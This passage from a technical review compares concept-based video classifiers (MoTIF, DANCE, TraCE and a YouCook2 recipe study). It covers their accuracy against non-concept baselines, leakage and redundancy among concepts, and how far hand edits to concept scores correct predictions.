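Keeping concepts apart lowers accuracy. On Something-Something v2, full attention was up to 10.1 points more accurate than separate attention. When both versions predicted the same class, a language model judge rated the explanations from separate attention better in 67.3% of 400 comparisons and those from full attention better in 17.3%. The judge compared only the explanations, so the result doesn't show which explanations were more faithful to their model.

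The next table compares MoTIF, using its largest encoder, with a bottleneck model that averages the same encoder's output over time and with VideoMAE V2, a video network without concepts.

| Dataset | Averaged concepts | MoTIF | VideoMAE V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 75.8% | 87.5% | not reported |
| HMDB51 | 77.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| UCF101 | 97.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Something-Something v2 | 33.6% | 40.4% | 76.8% |

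VideoMAE V2 uses a different encoder, so its lead doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by using concepts. The same problem affects the comparison between MoTIF and DANCE on HAA-100. MoTIF scored 89.9% with its largest encoder and 61.3% with a small one, while DANCE scored 70.7% with a different encoder.

MoTIF can learn to use the order of events. On artificial sequences whose class depended only on order, its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 21.1% when the researchers shuffled the windows. On Something-Something v2, one version's accuracy fell only from 30.0% to about 27% after shuffling. So even in a model with concepts for actions, most correct predictions on that dataset didn't depend on the order of the windows.

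Separate attention can't remove correlations already present in the scores it receives. If the matching model gives "bow" a high score whenever a target on a lawn appears, MoTIF will track that mixture over time. MoTIF removes near-duplicates by dropping one of any two phrases whose text vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. But this filter compares the meanings of phrases, not how often things appear together in videos, so it would keep both "bow" and "target" if their text vectors differed enough. The paper's main experiments don't include altered backgrounds.

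### Recipes in fine and coarse concepts

Yoshiyama and colleagues asked how detailed concepts need to be. They worked with longer videos, namely cooking videos from YouCook2, with 89 recipes, and videos of 44 household activities from ActivityNet. From written descriptions of the training videos, they made three sets of concepts:

- whole descriptions, such as "add some parmesan cheese and salt to pot";
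- verb phrases, such as "add salt to pot";
- objects and short actions, such as "parmesan cheese" and "add salt".

After near-duplicates were removed, each set contained between 6,211 and 10,492 concepts. The model scores six-second segments against all the concepts and passes the scores to a transformer that can combine them freely.

| Input to the transformer | Whole descriptions | Verb phrases | Objects and short actions |
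|---|---|---|---|
| All concept scores | 72.4% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| The 5 highest per segment | 84.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% |
| The 20 highest per segment | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.5% |

These are the results on YouCook2, where the same transformer reached 90.7% when given the encoder's features instead of concept scores. For the last set, the model kept the highest-scoring objects and the highest-scoring actions separately, so it used twice as many scores per segment.

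With the 20 highest scores, detail made almost no difference. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that coarse concepts may be enough, and suggest that the encoder responds mostly to the main verb and object. Leakage could also explain the result. If thousands of scores describe the video well however the concepts are worded, any large set would give similar accuracy. A list of 1,895 general cooking concepts, written by a language model without access to the dataset, still reached 86.6%. Repeating the experiment with phrases unrelated to cooking would show how much the wording matters.

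Because the transformer mixes the concepts, no single weight links a concept to a class. The researchers set one concept's scores to zero throughout the video and measured the drop in the probability of the correct class. For a video of miso soup, the largest drop was only about 0.007. They suggest that the evidence is spread over several steps of the recipe. The top two concepts, "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup" and "dissolve some miso in the boiling broth", are very similar, so the small drop may reflect the same redundancy that Kowal and colleagues found when they masked single concepts. The filter only removed phrases above a similarity of 0.92. The main experiments don't test mismatched backgrounds, such as one dish prepared in a kitchen typical of another.

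### Correcting a prediction by hand

Bottleneck models let a user change a concept score and see a new prediction immediately. DANCE labelled a cricket shot as a table tennis shot, largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and gave the right answer once researchers switched that concept off. Removing "bottle cap" stopped TraCE from predicting "opening bottle" for a clip of someone pushing an object. MoTIF mistook applying lipstick for shaving a beard until researchers removed "barber chair", which had scored high because the person was sitting down.

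*Concepts in Motion* also reports how often such edits correct misclassified videos when the correct class is among the model's top five predictions. Changing up to four concepts throughout each video corrected 80% of the errors on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. Changing the same number of scores in single windows corrected only 20% and 30%, respectively.

These rates show that editing a few concepts can be enough to change a prediction, but the editors knew the right answer. A user who doesn't know it has to judge from the video which concept is wrong, and might turn correct predictions into errors. A fairer test would give people a mix of correct and incorrect predictions without the answers, and measure accuracy before and after their edits.

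Setting a score to zero also doesn't always simulate the concept's absence. In MoTIF, a phrase that doesn't apply to a video may still have a similarity above zero. If "barber chair" typically scores 0.15 in videos without one and 0.25 in videos with one, setting it to zero lowers the score more than removing the chair would. It would be better to replace the score with its average in videos without the concept. Even then, if the score also reflects the room, the edit removes some of the evidence for the room.
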